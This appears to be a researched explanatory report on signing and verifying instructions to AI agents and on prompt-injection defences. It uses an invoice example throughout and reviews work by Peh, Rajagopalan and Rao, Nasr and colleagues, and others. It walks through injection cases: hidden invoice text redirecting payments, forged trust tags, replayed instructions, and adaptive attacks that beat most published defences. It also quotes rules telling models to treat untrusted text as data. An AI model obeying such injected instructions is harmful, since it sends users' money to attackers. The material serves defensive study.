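Public proposals do include cryptography for handling the code before launch. IPIQ's *Coordination of Pulse Repetition Frequency (PRF) Codes in Laser-Guided Applications* (2023) reproduces a US patent application for a dongle, a small plug-in device that a soldier uses to load a code into a weapon. The dongle is intended for ground combat, where many soldiers may mark targets in the same area and unauthorised people are more likely to get hold of weapons. It could have military-grade encryption and require a PIN or a thumbprint. Its owner could limit its use to, for example, five weapons or twelve hours.

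The patent office granted a version of the invention in April 2025. Gun Claims' *Coordination of pulse repetition frequency (PRF) codes in laser-guided applications* (2025) reproduces the first claim, in which the weapon accepts the code and becomes ready to fire only after checking that the dongle belongs to an authorised operator. The weapon loads an ordinary PRF code, which the designator still sends in the open.

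## How can an instruction to an AI agent be signed and checked?

Recording a digital signature does not reveal the secret key used to make it, so signatures avoid the pulse code's main weakness. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which applies signatures to orders for robots, explains that under the usual standard, an attacker who can collect valid signatures on any orders they choose should still be unable to produce one for a new order.

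Ordinary software called a gateway usually checks the signature on an instruction before the text reaches the AI agent's model. A language model is badly suited to this job because it predicts likely text, and checking a signature takes exact arithmetic on very large numbers.

### Signing the invoice instruction

Peh (2025), in *Prompt Fencing*, describes a simple version of the whole procedure. Software wraps each piece of text meant for the model in a "fence", a pair of tags that carry a few labels and a signature. The formula for the signature is

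σ = Sign(SK, H(C || M))

- *C* is the content, the exact text of the instruction.
- *M* is the metadata, a few labels that describe the text. One label gives its type (instructions, content or data) and another its rating (trusted, partially trusted or untrusted). Optional labels give its source and the time.
- || means that the software joins *C* and *M* end to end.
- *H* is a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length, here 256 bits. Changing one character gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one.
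- *SK* is the private key, which Peh calls the signing key.
- Sign is the signature algorithm. Peh uses a common one called Ed25519.
- σ (sigma) is the finished signature, which is 64 bytes long.

Suppose the user types "Pay today's invoice from Norwood Print, up to €500." The user's app gives this text four labels: type "instructions", rating "trusted", source "user", and the time, 9:30 on 2 March. It puts the labels in alphabetical order, joins them to the text, hashes the result and signs the hash. It then sends the text, the labels and the signature together.

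The gateway recalculates the hash from the text and labels it received, then runs a companion algorithm, Verify, on the hash, the signature and the public key. If the check succeeds, the gateway passes the instruction to the model; otherwise it rejects the whole prompt, including any other fences in it. If somebody changed €500 to €5,000 on the way, the new hash does not match the signature and the check fails. The procedure does not hide the instruction, so anyone who intercepts it can still read it.

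The meaning of a valid signature depends on who holds the key. In Peh's design, the application holds it and signs everything, including text from strangers. It would put the invoice in its own fence, labelled "content" and "untrusted", and sign that fence too. The signature shows only that the application attached this label to this text. Showing that the user wrote the instruction would require the user to have a personal key. Peh's suggested ratings are also more cautious than those in this example. They treat the developer's standing instructions as trusted, but text from a logged-in user as only partially trusted.

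Signing and checking add little time to a request. On a 2020 laptop, Peh's software took 1.30 milliseconds to make two fences and 0.94 milliseconds to check them. That is 2.24 milliseconds out of a request lasting about five seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for the model. The signature algorithm accounts for little of the 2.24 milliseconds. Its designers measured 36 microseconds to sign and 56 to verify on a much older server processor, and Peh attributes most of the rest to handling the text and to the programming language. Signing and checking do not ensure that the model then respects the labels, although Peh's own injection tests went well.

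### Agreeing on the exact bytes

A signature check works on an exact sequence of bytes, and software often changes a message's bytes without changing its meaning. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026), which concerns signed traffic between an agent and its model provider, describes how servers along the way may reorder a message's fields, clean up its spacing, or reassemble it after it arrives in pieces. If the sender had signed the raw bytes, the check would reject these legitimate messages. Usually, both sides therefore convert the message to a canonical form, one agreed way of writing it, before hashing. Peh's alphabetical order for the labels serves this purpose.

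Different instructions must also have different canonical forms. If software joined an account number and an amount with nothing in between, account 4471 with €200 and account 447 with €1,200 would both become 4471200, and one signature would be valid for both payments. Giving each field a name prevents this.

In *AuthGuard-R*, the operator signs a structured record of the mission instead of the user's sentence, which remains only as an explanation for people. For the invoice, the record might contain a payee, a maximum amount and a currency. This leaves the model less to interpret than the phrase "today's invoice" does, but someone has to fill in the fields before signing.

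The signature should also cover permissions. In *Authenticated Workflows* (2026), each request to a tool carries a signature over both its arguments and the policy that governs it. If the signature covered only the arguments, an attacker could leave a payment request unchanged but replace its strict policy with a loose one.

### A forged fence

Peh tested one forgery, against an application that rated restaurant reviews. The attacker's review contained a closing tag, meant to end the untrusted fence early, and then a new opening tag that marked the text as "trusted" and its source as "system". The new tag also had a plausible timestamp and a signature of the right length, and was followed by an order to return a rating of 100. The gateway rejected the prompt before it reached the model because the signature did not match the text and labels.

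A single test is weak evidence about Peh's software, but repeating it a thousand times with other invented signatures would add little, because the chance of guessing a valid Ed25519 signature without the private key is negligible. Mistakes are more likely in the code around the signature, such as the part that decides where a fence begins and ends. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) ran 473 attacks against another system that checks signed records and found one implementation flaw, which he then patched.

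Under Peh's rule, the gateway refuses a whole prompt if it contains one bad fence. A stranger who cannot forge a fence can therefore paste a broken one into an invoice, and the invoice will go unpaid because the gateway refuses every prompt that contains it. Peh leaves such denial-of-service attacks out of scope. An application can avoid this one by replacing the angle brackets in outside text with escape codes before wrapping it, so that the fake tags no longer count as tags.

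### A genuine instruction, sent twice

If the gateway still accepts an old instruction, an attacker can resend it instead of forging a new one. Suppose an attacker keeps a copy of the fence from 2 March and sends it to the gateway again on 2 April. The check succeeds because the text, labels and signature are unchanged since the user's app made them. But "today's invoice" now refers to a different invoice, perhaps one the attacker has just sent in Norwood Print's name.

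Peh's fences can carry an optional timestamp, but the published verification steps don't include checking it against the current time. To prevent replay, the signature must also cover a nonce, an expiry time and a named recipient.

A nonce is a random number that the sender uses only once. The gateway stores the nonce of every instruction it accepts and rejects any later instruction with the same nonce. This stops the copy from 2 April if the original arrived. If the attacker intercepted the original and held it back, the gateway has no record of its nonce and will accept the instruction a month late.

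An expiry time closes that gap. An instruction valid for five minutes can't be used in April, whether or not it ever arrived. The nonce is still needed, because without it the same instruction could be used to pay an invoice twice within those five minutes. The expiry time also lets the gateway delete a nonce once the instruction that carried it has expired.

Naming the recipient in the signed text matters when the user has more than one agent. If one agent handles the household's bills and another handles a business, each may have its own gateway with its own list of used nonces. An instruction that the household agent has already carried out would then look new to the business agent's gateway. If the signed text names the household agent, the business agent's gateway rejects the instruction.

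*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a working system of this kind. Each user has a personal key, and every message carries an authentication tag calculated from five fields: the user, the session, a hash of the message, a nonce and the time. The gateway first checks that the time is within 300 seconds of its own clock, then that the tag is correct, and finally that the nonce is new. None of the fields identifies the recipient, though the session identifier partly serves that purpose. If several copies of the gateway run side by side, they must share one list of used nonces, or each copy could accept the same message once.

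The user and the gateway share the key for these tags, so either could have produced any given tag. The gateway can still verify that a message came from the user, but the tag would not settle a later dispute with a bank, because the user could say that the gateway's owner had made up the instruction. A digital signature avoids this problem because the gateway has only the public key and cannot sign with it.

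Leong tested such checks on 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records in an agent's memory. The software rejected them all before any model ran. He presents this as a test that the code works as designed, not as an estimate of how well the system would withstand a determined attacker.

### Instructions that the agent writes

The user signs one instruction, but the agent needs several steps to carry it out. It might write "find today's email from Norwood Print", then "read the attached invoice", then "pay €480 to account 4471". In a larger system it may hand them to other agents. The user has not signed any of these steps, and a stranger's text may have influenced the later ones.

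*Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) proposes a way to authenticate derived prompts, which are prompts that arise from earlier ones. Every prompt becomes a signed record containing its text, an identifier, a policy and a reference to its parent, the prompt that led to it. The record also includes the text and signature of both the parent and the root, the prompt that started the whole task. For example, when a request to pay €480 reaches the payment tool, the tool's software can trace it to the instruction "Pay today's invoice from Norwood Print, up to €500". Each record holds information from at most three prompts, however long the chain becomes.

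The policy sets out what the agent may do. It has a list of allowed actions (*A*), a list of denied actions (*D*) and a set of limits. At each step the software combines the parent's policy with those of the tool and the organisation:

A(new) = A(parent) ∩ A(tool) ∩ A(organisation)

D(new) = D(parent) ∪ D(tool) ∪ D(organisation)

The sign ∩ keeps only what appears on every list, and ∪ keeps what appears on any of them. For the limits, the strictest one applies. When the agent moves from reading the invoice to paying it, the calculation could look like this:

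| Policy | Allowed | Denied | Limit per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent prompt | read email, read invoices, pay from current account | change passwords | €500 |
| Payment tool | pay from current account, pay from savings | pay cryptocurrency wallets | €10,000 |
| Company | read email, read invoices, pay from current account, pay from savings | open payroll records | €2,000 |
| New prompt | pay from current account | change passwords, pay cryptocurrency wallets, open payroll records | €500 |

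The new prompt allows payments from the current account, the only action on all three lists. It does not allow any use of the savings because the parent prompt did not, although both the tool and the company would have allowed it.

From these rules, Rajagopalan and Rao prove that permissions can only shrink. An intersection contains only what appears in all of its lists, so no chain of prompts can allow an action that the root did not. An action denied at one step stays denied at every later step. The system also limits the length of a chain. These results hold whatever the model writes, as long as the software applies the rules at every step.

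### A memory that shows changes

An attacker might change the agent's memory of what has happened instead of the prompts, for example by adding a line identifying the user as an administrator. Rajagopalan and Rao protect this memory, which they call authenticated context, with a sequence number and a hash chain.

The sequence number goes up by one at every step, and each signed request to a tool includes the current number. If a payment request includes the number 3, the current number is 4 after the payment. A copy of the request still has the number 3, so the software rejects it.

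The hash chain ties each state of the memory to everything before it:

Hₙ₊₁ = SHA-256(Hₙ || σ || result)

Here Hₙ is the hash after step *n*, σ is the signature on the request for the next step, and the result is what the tool returned. If the agent fetches the email in step 1 and reads the invoice in step 2, H₂ depends on the text of the invoice and, through H₁, on the text of the email. If someone later changes a word in the stored email, H₁ and every hash after it change. The software recalculates the chain, finds that the hashes no longer match and stops.

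The hash chain exposes changes made after a tool returns its result, but it can't detect malicious content that was already in the result. If the email tool fetches an invoice with a hidden instruction, the tool signs it, the chain includes it, and every check succeeds because the invoice hasn't changed since the tool fetched it.

### How the scheme did in its own evaluation

Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system detected every attack, raised no false alarms and slowed operation by 1.8 per cent. They sorted the attacks into 24 variants in six categories: four of injection, five of obfuscation (such as writing a forbidden file name in pieces), five of gradual rephrasing, three of tampering with memory, four of combining harmless tools, and three of replay.

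This evidence is much weaker than the figure suggests. The paper does not name the models, give the number of trials, or describe the harmless tasks on which false alarms could have occurred. Its appendix lists an example of each attack with the defence that should stop it, which explains the design but does not measure how well it works. According to a footnote, the full details will follow "upon acceptance", and the speed figure is based on an earlier report about the underlying platform, MACAW. Rajagopalan's company, MACAW Security, owns that platform and so has a commercial interest in the result.

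The five kinds of rephrasing, such as requesting "authentication files" instead of "passwords", also fall outside the mathematical guarantees. The system tries to catch them by using a language model to judge how far the new prompt has drifted from the root prompt. In one of the examples, three models vote. An attacker may be able to mislead these models too. The paper classes this layer as advisory but still counts the rephrased attacks towards the 100 per cent.

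### A valid signature from a misled agent

In this scheme the agent signs both the root prompt and its derived prompts with its own key. It signs the root prompt after looking up the user's role and permissions. The signatures show which agent issued a prompt and that nobody has changed it since, but they cannot show that the user wanted it.

Suppose the Norwood Print invoice contains a line in white text stating that the company has changed banks and now uses account 9902. The model takes the account number from that line and writes "pay €480 to account 9902". The agent's software signs this prompt, as it signs every prompt the model writes. When the payment tool checks the prompt, the signature is valid, the parent and root are genuine, the sequence number is right and the hash chain is intact.

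The permissions are the only remaining defense. The payment requested in the prompt is less than €500 from the current account, which the policy in the table allows, so the money goes to the attacker. The policy would have blocked a request for €5,000 or for the payroll records. The permissions limit what a misled agent can do, and the signatures only prevent anyone from tampering with the permissions. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their methods do not verify intent or prevent the misuse of legitimate permissions. They call writing good policies their biggest limitation.

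Leong measured this gap in a file-management system. He gave an agent a valid token, a signed record that allowed it to delete files in one part of the system. No file outside that part was lost in any of his 1,350 trials. But in 31 of the 42 trials that tested a misused token, the agent deleted files inside the permitted part. These deletions passed the checks because the token covered them.

Kodathala found something similar when he tested his system on simulated banking tasks whose data contained injected instructions. The system blocked all seven harmful requests that the two models made. The tags on the user's messages did not stop these requests, because the injected instruction reached the tool under the user's own verified identity. Only a list of known payees stopped it, and that list also blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee.

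One way to close the gap is for the user to sign the steps as well. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this with a single signature. Before the task begins, someone lists the permitted steps and the limits on each. Every step includes a hash of the next one, and the user signs only the head of the list. Because the head fixes the first step, which fixes the second and so on, the signature covers them all. The software then releases one step at a time and allows only a request that fits it. A misled model can still write "pay €480 to account 9902", but if the signed step names account 4471, the request fails.

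This suits routine office work in which people know the steps in advance. Weng and colleagues exclude agents that choose their own tools and details as they go. The invoice example falls between these cases, because the user knows there will be a payment but may not know the account number until the agent has read the invoice.

### Code words, tags and permissions

Earlier proposals used the words "signed" and "encrypted" loosely. *Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024) uses "signing" to mean replacing a sensitive word with a secret one. When an authorised user asks to delete a file, software changes "delete" to "toeowx" before the model reads the request, and the model is set up to act on "toeowx" but never on "delete". In Suo's tests, attackers who did not know the secret word failed every time. The word is a password, and it has the same weakness as a pulse code.

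*FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to real authentication. Its software uses a secret key to generate five new tags for every query. One tag marks the user's instruction and another marks the outside text. The model has to sort its output with the other three, putting its answer to the user inside one and its answers to any other instructions inside another. Ordinary software then keeps only what is inside the tag for the user's answer. An attacker cannot know the tags in advance, but the method still relies on the model to put each answer inside the right tag.

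Wang and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks, which are designed to get around a defence the attacker knows. The injected text told the model to put the attacker's answer in the authorised section. None of these attacks worked on GPT-3.5. On the small open model Llama 3 8B, between 26 and 34 per cent succeeded in one set of tests and none in another. The tags were equally secret for both models, so the difference came from how well each model followed the sorting rules. Weng and colleagues have since developed their own attacks on FATH, which they cite as a reason not to have the model do the final check.

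*Encrypted Prompt* (Chan, 2025) attaches a set of permissions to each prompt, along with a key that lets the server detect changes to them. Despite the method's name, the user's words stay readable. The permissions can vary over time. For instance, if the user has not entered a password in the last five minutes, the server may refuse to email confidential data and may ask for further proof of identity. Chan notes that the method cannot stop a harmful action that the current permissions allow. Rajagopalan and Rao's scheme, from a year later, has the same limit.

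*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a variant in which each tag around an input contains a short hash of that input, and compares this to signing requests between web services. The paper describes the hash as depending on the input's origin, content and metadata, but does not mention a key. Leaving out a key would be a serious omission in practice, because an attacker who changed the text could then calculate a new hash to match.

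Neelou and colleagues also discuss invoice fraud, in which hidden text replaces a supplier's account number with the attacker's. In their plan, the hashes only provide a record for later investigation. Stopping the payment requires other measures, such as barring the agent from scheduling payments or having a person confirm the account number. They report no experiments.

### Stolen keys

A signature proves only that somebody used the private key, so a thief who copies the key can sign instructions that pass every check described so far, with new nonces and correct expiry times. An organisation can make theft harder by keeping its most important keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs messages without releasing the key. A thief may still be able to use the device to sign instructions.

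Peh recommends separate keys for different levels of trust, so that someone who steals the key for outside documents cannot sign the developer's instructions. The experiments used a single key for everything, which was simpler but would not be safe in a real system. Peh also recommends replacing the keys in daily use every 30 to 90 days, a practice called key rotation. On a 90-day schedule, a thief who copies a key on its first day can use it for almost three months unless someone notices and cancels it.

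A stolen key remains dangerous for a while after it is replaced, because the gateway must keep accepting it while fences signed with it are still in use. During that time, the thief can sign a new instruction and backdate it, since the signer fills in the timestamp. The gateway cannot tell it from a genuine old fence. Peh advises re-signing important texts after each key change, which lets the gateway stop accepting the old key sooner.

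With shared keys, the gateway is also a target. In Kodathala's system, it holds a copy of every user's key, so an intruder who takes control of it can forge messages from any of them. A gateway that checks digital signatures needs only public keys, which can't be used to forge messages, though an intruder who controls it could still switch off the check.

The agent also must not be able to use the user's private key on its own. If it can get the user's signature without the user's approval, a misled agent can obtain a genuine signature on a payment to the attacker. The key is safer on the user's phone, in an app that shows the instruction and waits for the user to approve it before signing.

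### Who is able to sign?

A text can be signed only if its author has a key, and the signature is useful only if the gateway has a record of whose key it is. The developer's standing instructions easily meet both conditions. They rarely change, so the developer can sign them once and reuse the signature, as Peh did. The user's instructions meet the conditions once the user has registered a key. The company that makes a tool can sign the tool's description, and the tool can sign its results.

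Text that the tools fetch is harder to check. The email tool's signature on the invoice shows that the message was in the mailbox, but not that the account number is right. Norwood Print could confirm the number by signing its own invoices. If the gateway had obtained the company's public key earlier, it would detect when a stranger changed the account number or sent a fake invoice in the company's name.

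The gateway has no key on record to compare with a new supplier's. Anyone can create a pair of keys in a fraction of a second, attach the name "Norwood Print" to them and sign an invoice. The signature would be valid, but it would prove only that the signer holds the private key.

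## Will a language model follow only the instructions marked as genuine?

A language model will usually follow only the instructions marked as genuine, but nobody can yet guarantee it. After the gateway checks the signatures, the model receives labeled text, and nothing in the way it is built forces its output to respect the labels. Developers have found several methods that make models respect labels more often, though attackers who know how a method works have beaten most of the published ones. Models from late 2026 resist injected instructions far better than those from 2025, but some injections still succeed.

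### What the gateway hands over

Suppose the user's instruction to pay Norwood Print and the invoice both reach the gateway in signed fences with valid signatures. The gateway passes the prompt to the model. In Peh's design, it may remove the signatures first, because the model cannot check them and a signature is just 88 meaningless characters to it. The labels, such as "trusted" and "untrusted", stay in the prompt as ordinary words and become tokens like the rest of the text.

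A seeker's electronics discard a flash that arrives outside the time window, so the flash has no effect on the fins. A language model has no such switch. Most models combine information from earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention, which gives each token a weight:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

Here *n* is the number of tokens so far, and *sᵢ* is a score that the model calculates for token *i*. The exponential function exp is always positive, so every weight is positive. If two tokens score 5 and a third scores 0, the third gets about 0.3 per cent of the weight. A model repeats this calculation in dozens of layers, and a small influence in an early layer can grow in later ones.

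Cutting the weight of the invoice to zero would not help, because the agent has to read the invoice to pay it. The model must use the line with the account number as information without following the line below it as an order, though both are plain English from the same untrusted source. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, note that ordinary language, unlike a database query, has no grammar by which software could tell an order from information. A model can learn the distinction only from its training or from rules in the prompt, and either produces a tendency that the right wording may overcome.

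### Peh's injection tests

In October 2025, Peh tested two leading models of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the application that rates restaurant reviews. The application should give a rating of at most 5. Every other review contained an injection that imitated the end of the review and then added a fake system note with a request for a rating of 100.

Each model processed 100 reviews three times as plain text and three times with fences, and so received 150 injections in each condition.

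| Model | Successful injections, plain text | Successful injections, fences and written rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 141 of 150 (94%) | 0 of 150 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 119 of 150 (79%) | 0 of 150 |
| Both | 260 of 300 (87%) | 0 of 300 |

Chance cannot explain a difference this large. When an event never occurs in *n* independent trials, statisticians often take 3/*n* as an upper limit on its true rate. For these 300 injections the limit is 1 per cent, but it applies only to the one technique they all used.

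It is harder to tell what stopped the injections, because the fenced prompts had labels and signatures but also began with written rules that the plain prompts lacked. The rules required the model to follow instructions only from trusted fences, to treat everything in an untrusted fence as data, and to ignore any system notes or commands there. The injection was a fake system note in an untrusted fence, so the rules described almost exactly the attack that followed.

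The signatures cannot have stopped the attacks, because nobody forged a fence in these trials. The software wrapped each review, including the injection, in a properly signed fence marked "untrusted", so the gateway had no reason to reject any of the 300 attacks and passed them all to the model. The model would have had the same useful information if the software had filled the signature field with random characters and skipped the check. The signature mattered only in Peh's separate test, where the gateway caught a forged fence.

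Peh did not run three conditions that would have separated the possible causes: labels and rules without signatures, rules without labels, and labels without rules. Unsigned labels with the same rules would probably have worked just as well, since the model would have received nearly the same text.

Peh also wrote the attacks to defeat an unprotected prompt and did not rewrite them after adding the fences, although a real attacker who encountered the fences would. Peh calls the result a proof of concept, says that current models may still execute instructions from untrusted text, and expects consistent enforcement only from future models whose training covers fences.

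### Markers that a stranger cannot type

Peh's labels are ordinary text, so the gateway needs signatures to tell a real one from a copy. Developers who control the model can more simply reserve some entries in its vocabulary, which is a numbered list of tokens, for markers that no ordinary text produces. One marker might open the user's turn and another a tool's result. If a stranger types the name of a marker into an invoice, the software splits it into ordinary letters or deletes it.

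StruQ, which Sizhe Chen and colleagues published in 2024, builds a defence from this idea. The application keeps the instruction and the outside data apart until software joins them with reserved markers and removes any imitation markers from the data. The researchers also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. In some examples the data contains an extra instruction, but the correct answer always responds only to the real one. After this training, the model mostly ignores instructions that come after the data marker.

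If one trustworthy program assembles the whole prompt, a reserved marker is as hard to forge as a signed label and doesn't require a key. Signatures become useful when text has passed through other people's servers, because the program then needs proof of what the user originally wrote. After checking the signature, it can put the text behind the right marker and discard the signature.

The markers show where the invoice begins and ends, but the model still has to learn from fine-tuning to ignore instructions inside it. This worked well in StruQ's early tests, where most of the attacks had success rates close to zero.

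### Training a model to prefer the right answer

StruQ's training examples show only correct answers. SecAlign, a later method from an overlapping group of researchers, pairs each correct answer with a wrong one. For the invoice, the prompt would contain the user's instruction and an invoice with a hidden order to pay account 9902. The good answer pays account 4471, and the bad one obeys the hidden order. Training then widens the gap between them, which we can write as

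d = log(P(good) / P₀(good)) − log(P(bad) / P₀(bad))

- *P*(good) and *P*(bad) are the probabilities that the model in training gives to the two answers.
- *P₀*(good) and *P₀*(bad) are the probabilities that the original model gave them.

The quantity that training tries to reduce is

loss = log(1 + exp(−βd))

where β is a constant that controls how far the model may move from the original. At the start, *d* is zero. If the original model gave each answer a probability of 50 per cent, and training moves them to 99 and 1 per cent, *d* rises to about 4.6 and the loss falls.

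The bad answer becomes unlikely on prompts like those in training, but its probability never reaches zero. The formula also has no term for prompts unlike those in training. The method relies on the model generalising from the attacks its developers thought of to attacks they did not anticipate.

Attacks on Meta SecAlign, a 2025 version for agents, succeeded 2 per cent of the time on AgentDojo. AgentDojo is a widely used set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks in which some of the data contains injections.

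### Ranking the speakers

Most commercial models now learn some form of instruction hierarchy, an approach OpenAI researchers described in 2024. The hierarchy ranks the sources that can appear in the context, with the developer's standing instructions first, then the user's messages, then tool results. Reserved markers identify the source of each piece of text.

In the training data, some lower-ranked text agrees with the higher-ranked instructions and some conflicts with them. If a user asks for a poem and then asks for it in Spanish, the model should comply with both requests. If a web page contains an order to forward the user's emails, the model is trained to produce the output it would have produced without the order.

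A ranking is more flexible than a rule that data never contains instructions. That flexibility is necessary because a user may ask an agent to follow the steps on a web page. But it also means the model has to judge each case, such as whether "send payment to the account below" on an invoice conflicts with what the user wants or is a normal part of an invoice.

Early versions of this training often failed to stop attacks. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests by Jia and colleagues on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that was trained this way. Existing attacks that had not been adapted to the model scored 0.68 on one set of tests and 0.75 on another, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 means complete success for the attacker.

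### Labels built into the numbers

Reserved markers appear only at the start and end of a passage, so a token in the middle of a long invoice may be thousands of tokens from the nearest marker. Two other methods label every token.

A model first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token in later calculations. In an ordinary model, the word "pay" has the same embedding in the user's instruction and in a stranger's invoice, so the model has to infer the word's source from the surrounding text.

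Instructional Segment Embedding, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a second list of numbers that depends only on the source:

input = E(token) + S(source)

*E* is the usual embedding, and *S* is one of three lists of numbers, depending on whether the text is the developer's instructions, the user's instructions or outside data. The model learns these lists in training. The word "pay" therefore starts out as different numbers in the instruction and in the invoice. Wu and colleagues reported that accuracy under attack rose by up to 15.75 per cent on average on one group of tests and up to 18.68 per cent on another.

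ASIDE, a 2025 method from Zverev and colleagues, rotates the embeddings of data instead. It takes the numbers two at a time and turns each pair through 90 degrees:

(a, b) → (−b, a)

For example, (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The new pair has the same length as the old one and is perpendicular to it, since 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. Every data token therefore starts out with a vector that points in a different direction from that of the same token in an instruction. The rotation is fixed, so the model has nothing extra to store, but it needs fine-tuning to work with rotated data.

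Zverev's group measured the effect with a test that places a short extra request first among the instructions and then in the data. A model that separates the two well follows the request when it is among the instructions and ignores it when it is in the data. Narisetty and colleagues report that in earlier work with this kind of test, models did not maintain a usable separation, and neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably produced one. ASIDE raised the scores considerably without making the models less useful. It also made them more resistant to injection, although the training examples contained no injections.

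The software applies these labels to the numbers after the text has arrived, so no wording in an invoice can change them. In that respect they resemble the separate channel that the telephone companies introduced for their commands. However, a telephone switch with that separate channel took no commands from the voice channel, while in ASIDE the rotated and unrotated tokens mix in every later layer, and the model still has to learn to treat them differently.

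### When the attacker knows the defence

A fixed test uses a list of attacks written without the new defence in mind. A good score shows that the defence stops those attacks, which its developers may have used to train the model. Someone who puts an injection in an invoice can try a different attack.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks. In most of their automated attacks, a program proposes a batch of texts, tries them against the defended model, scores the results, and uses the best ones to propose the next batch. In one version, the program is a language model that learns from the scores. The team also ran a contest in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

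Ten of the twelve defences address prompt injection.

| Defence | Method | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off text with delimiters and tells the model how to treat it | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | over 95% |
| StruQ | Reserved markers and fine-tuning | every case tried |
| Meta SecAlign | Preference training | 96% |
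| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate model screens text for injections | over 90% each |
| PIGuard | A separate model screens text for injections | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the outside text stops a model from repeating a secret | every case tried |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

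The other two defences guard against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden material out of a model, and adaptive attacks beat them 96 to 100 per cent of the time. Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each defence on the tasks its own developers had chosen, so the rows cannot be used to rank the defences. PIGuard's 71 per cent, for example, does not make it a better choice than Meta SecAlign.

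Spotlighting is the most relevant defence to Peh's experiment because it is close to the condition that experiment lacked, which is labels and rules without signatures. Nasr and colleagues found that AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1 per cent against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, close to the zero rate in Peh's experiment. Their adaptive attack succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both. They used different models and tasks from Peh, so this figure does not apply directly to Peh's experiment. But a signature would not have changed it, because the attacks worked through the meaning of the text and did not need to forge a delimiter.

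Some of the successful texts presented the attacker's task as a step that the agent had to finish before it could do what the user wanted. For the invoice, the equivalent is a plausible claim about what the payment requires. A model that fully respects the user's authority can still carry out the attacker's task, because it treats that task as part of the user's. Repeating the user's request, as Prompt Sandwiching does, only makes the model more likely to complete the steps that seem to lead to it. Other attacks, especially on StruQ and similar methods, imitated the style of a developer's instructions. The attackers could not type the reserved markers, but the model responded to text that merely read like instructions from the developer.

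The automated attacks had advantages that a stranger with an invoice may lack. They could retry many times, and against the screening models they received a confidence score after each try. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, because they were testing whether a defence could fail at all. But the people in the contest had only limited information and feedback, and between them they broke every scenario. When the team compared the two on a selected set, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time and the humans, taken together, 100 per cent. A stranger can also rehearse on a personal account with the same public model before sending anything to a victim.

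Other teams have reached similar results. Narisetty and colleagues report that Jia's group used an automated search to raise the attack score against StruQ to between 0.80 and 1.00 on one set of tests and to about 1.00 on another. The scores against SecAlign were somewhat lower, at 0.46 and 0.88. Pandya's group used knowledge of the models' internal structure to attack StruQ, SecAlign and one successor, and succeeded at rates of up to 85 to 95 per cent on prompts it had not used to develop the attack.

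Cryptographers' claim that nobody can forge a signature covers every attack that uses a realistic amount of computing power, and it rests on the difficulty of a mathematical problem that people have tried for decades to solve. No comparable claim exists for a model following only the instructions marked as genuine. Nasr and colleagues write that a test can at best fail to show that a defence is broken.

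### The hundredth attempt

A low success rate for a single attempt can understate the risk, because an attacker who fails with one invoice can easily send another with different wording.

Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, succeeded far more often when the attacker had more attempts. In tests with adaptive attacks by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, the attacker succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred. Narisetty and colleagues cite these figures from Anthropic.

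We can compare these rates with what would happen if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, *p*. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is then

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Attempts | Measured | With an independent 4.7% chance each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The measured rate is close to the calculated one for ten attempts but far lower for a hundred. The likely reason is that 4.7 per cent is an average over different situations, including some where ten attempts are usually enough and others where even a hundred are not. Narisetty and colleagues describe the failure probability as climbing toward certainty. That overstates what these three numbers show, since in more than a third of cases the attacker had not succeeded after a hundred attempts.

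Some of an agent's tasks may be safer than the simple formula suggests, and quite safe even against a patient attacker. But the average does not show the owner which tasks those are, and an attacker who tries many tasks will find the weak ones.

The same arithmetic applies when an attacker sends one email to many people. If an injection has a 4.7 per cent chance of succeeding against each of 1,000 agents, the attacker can expect about 47 successes. If the agents all run the same model, the results will probably cluster, with one wording failing against almost all of them and another succeeding against hundreds.

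### How the models of 2026 perform

Developers publish test results for a new model in a document called a system card. System cards from 2026 report much lower rates for some kinds of work than for others.

According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that none of 200 prompt injection attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even without additional safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. An agent that pays invoices by clicking through a bank's website is closer to the second case.

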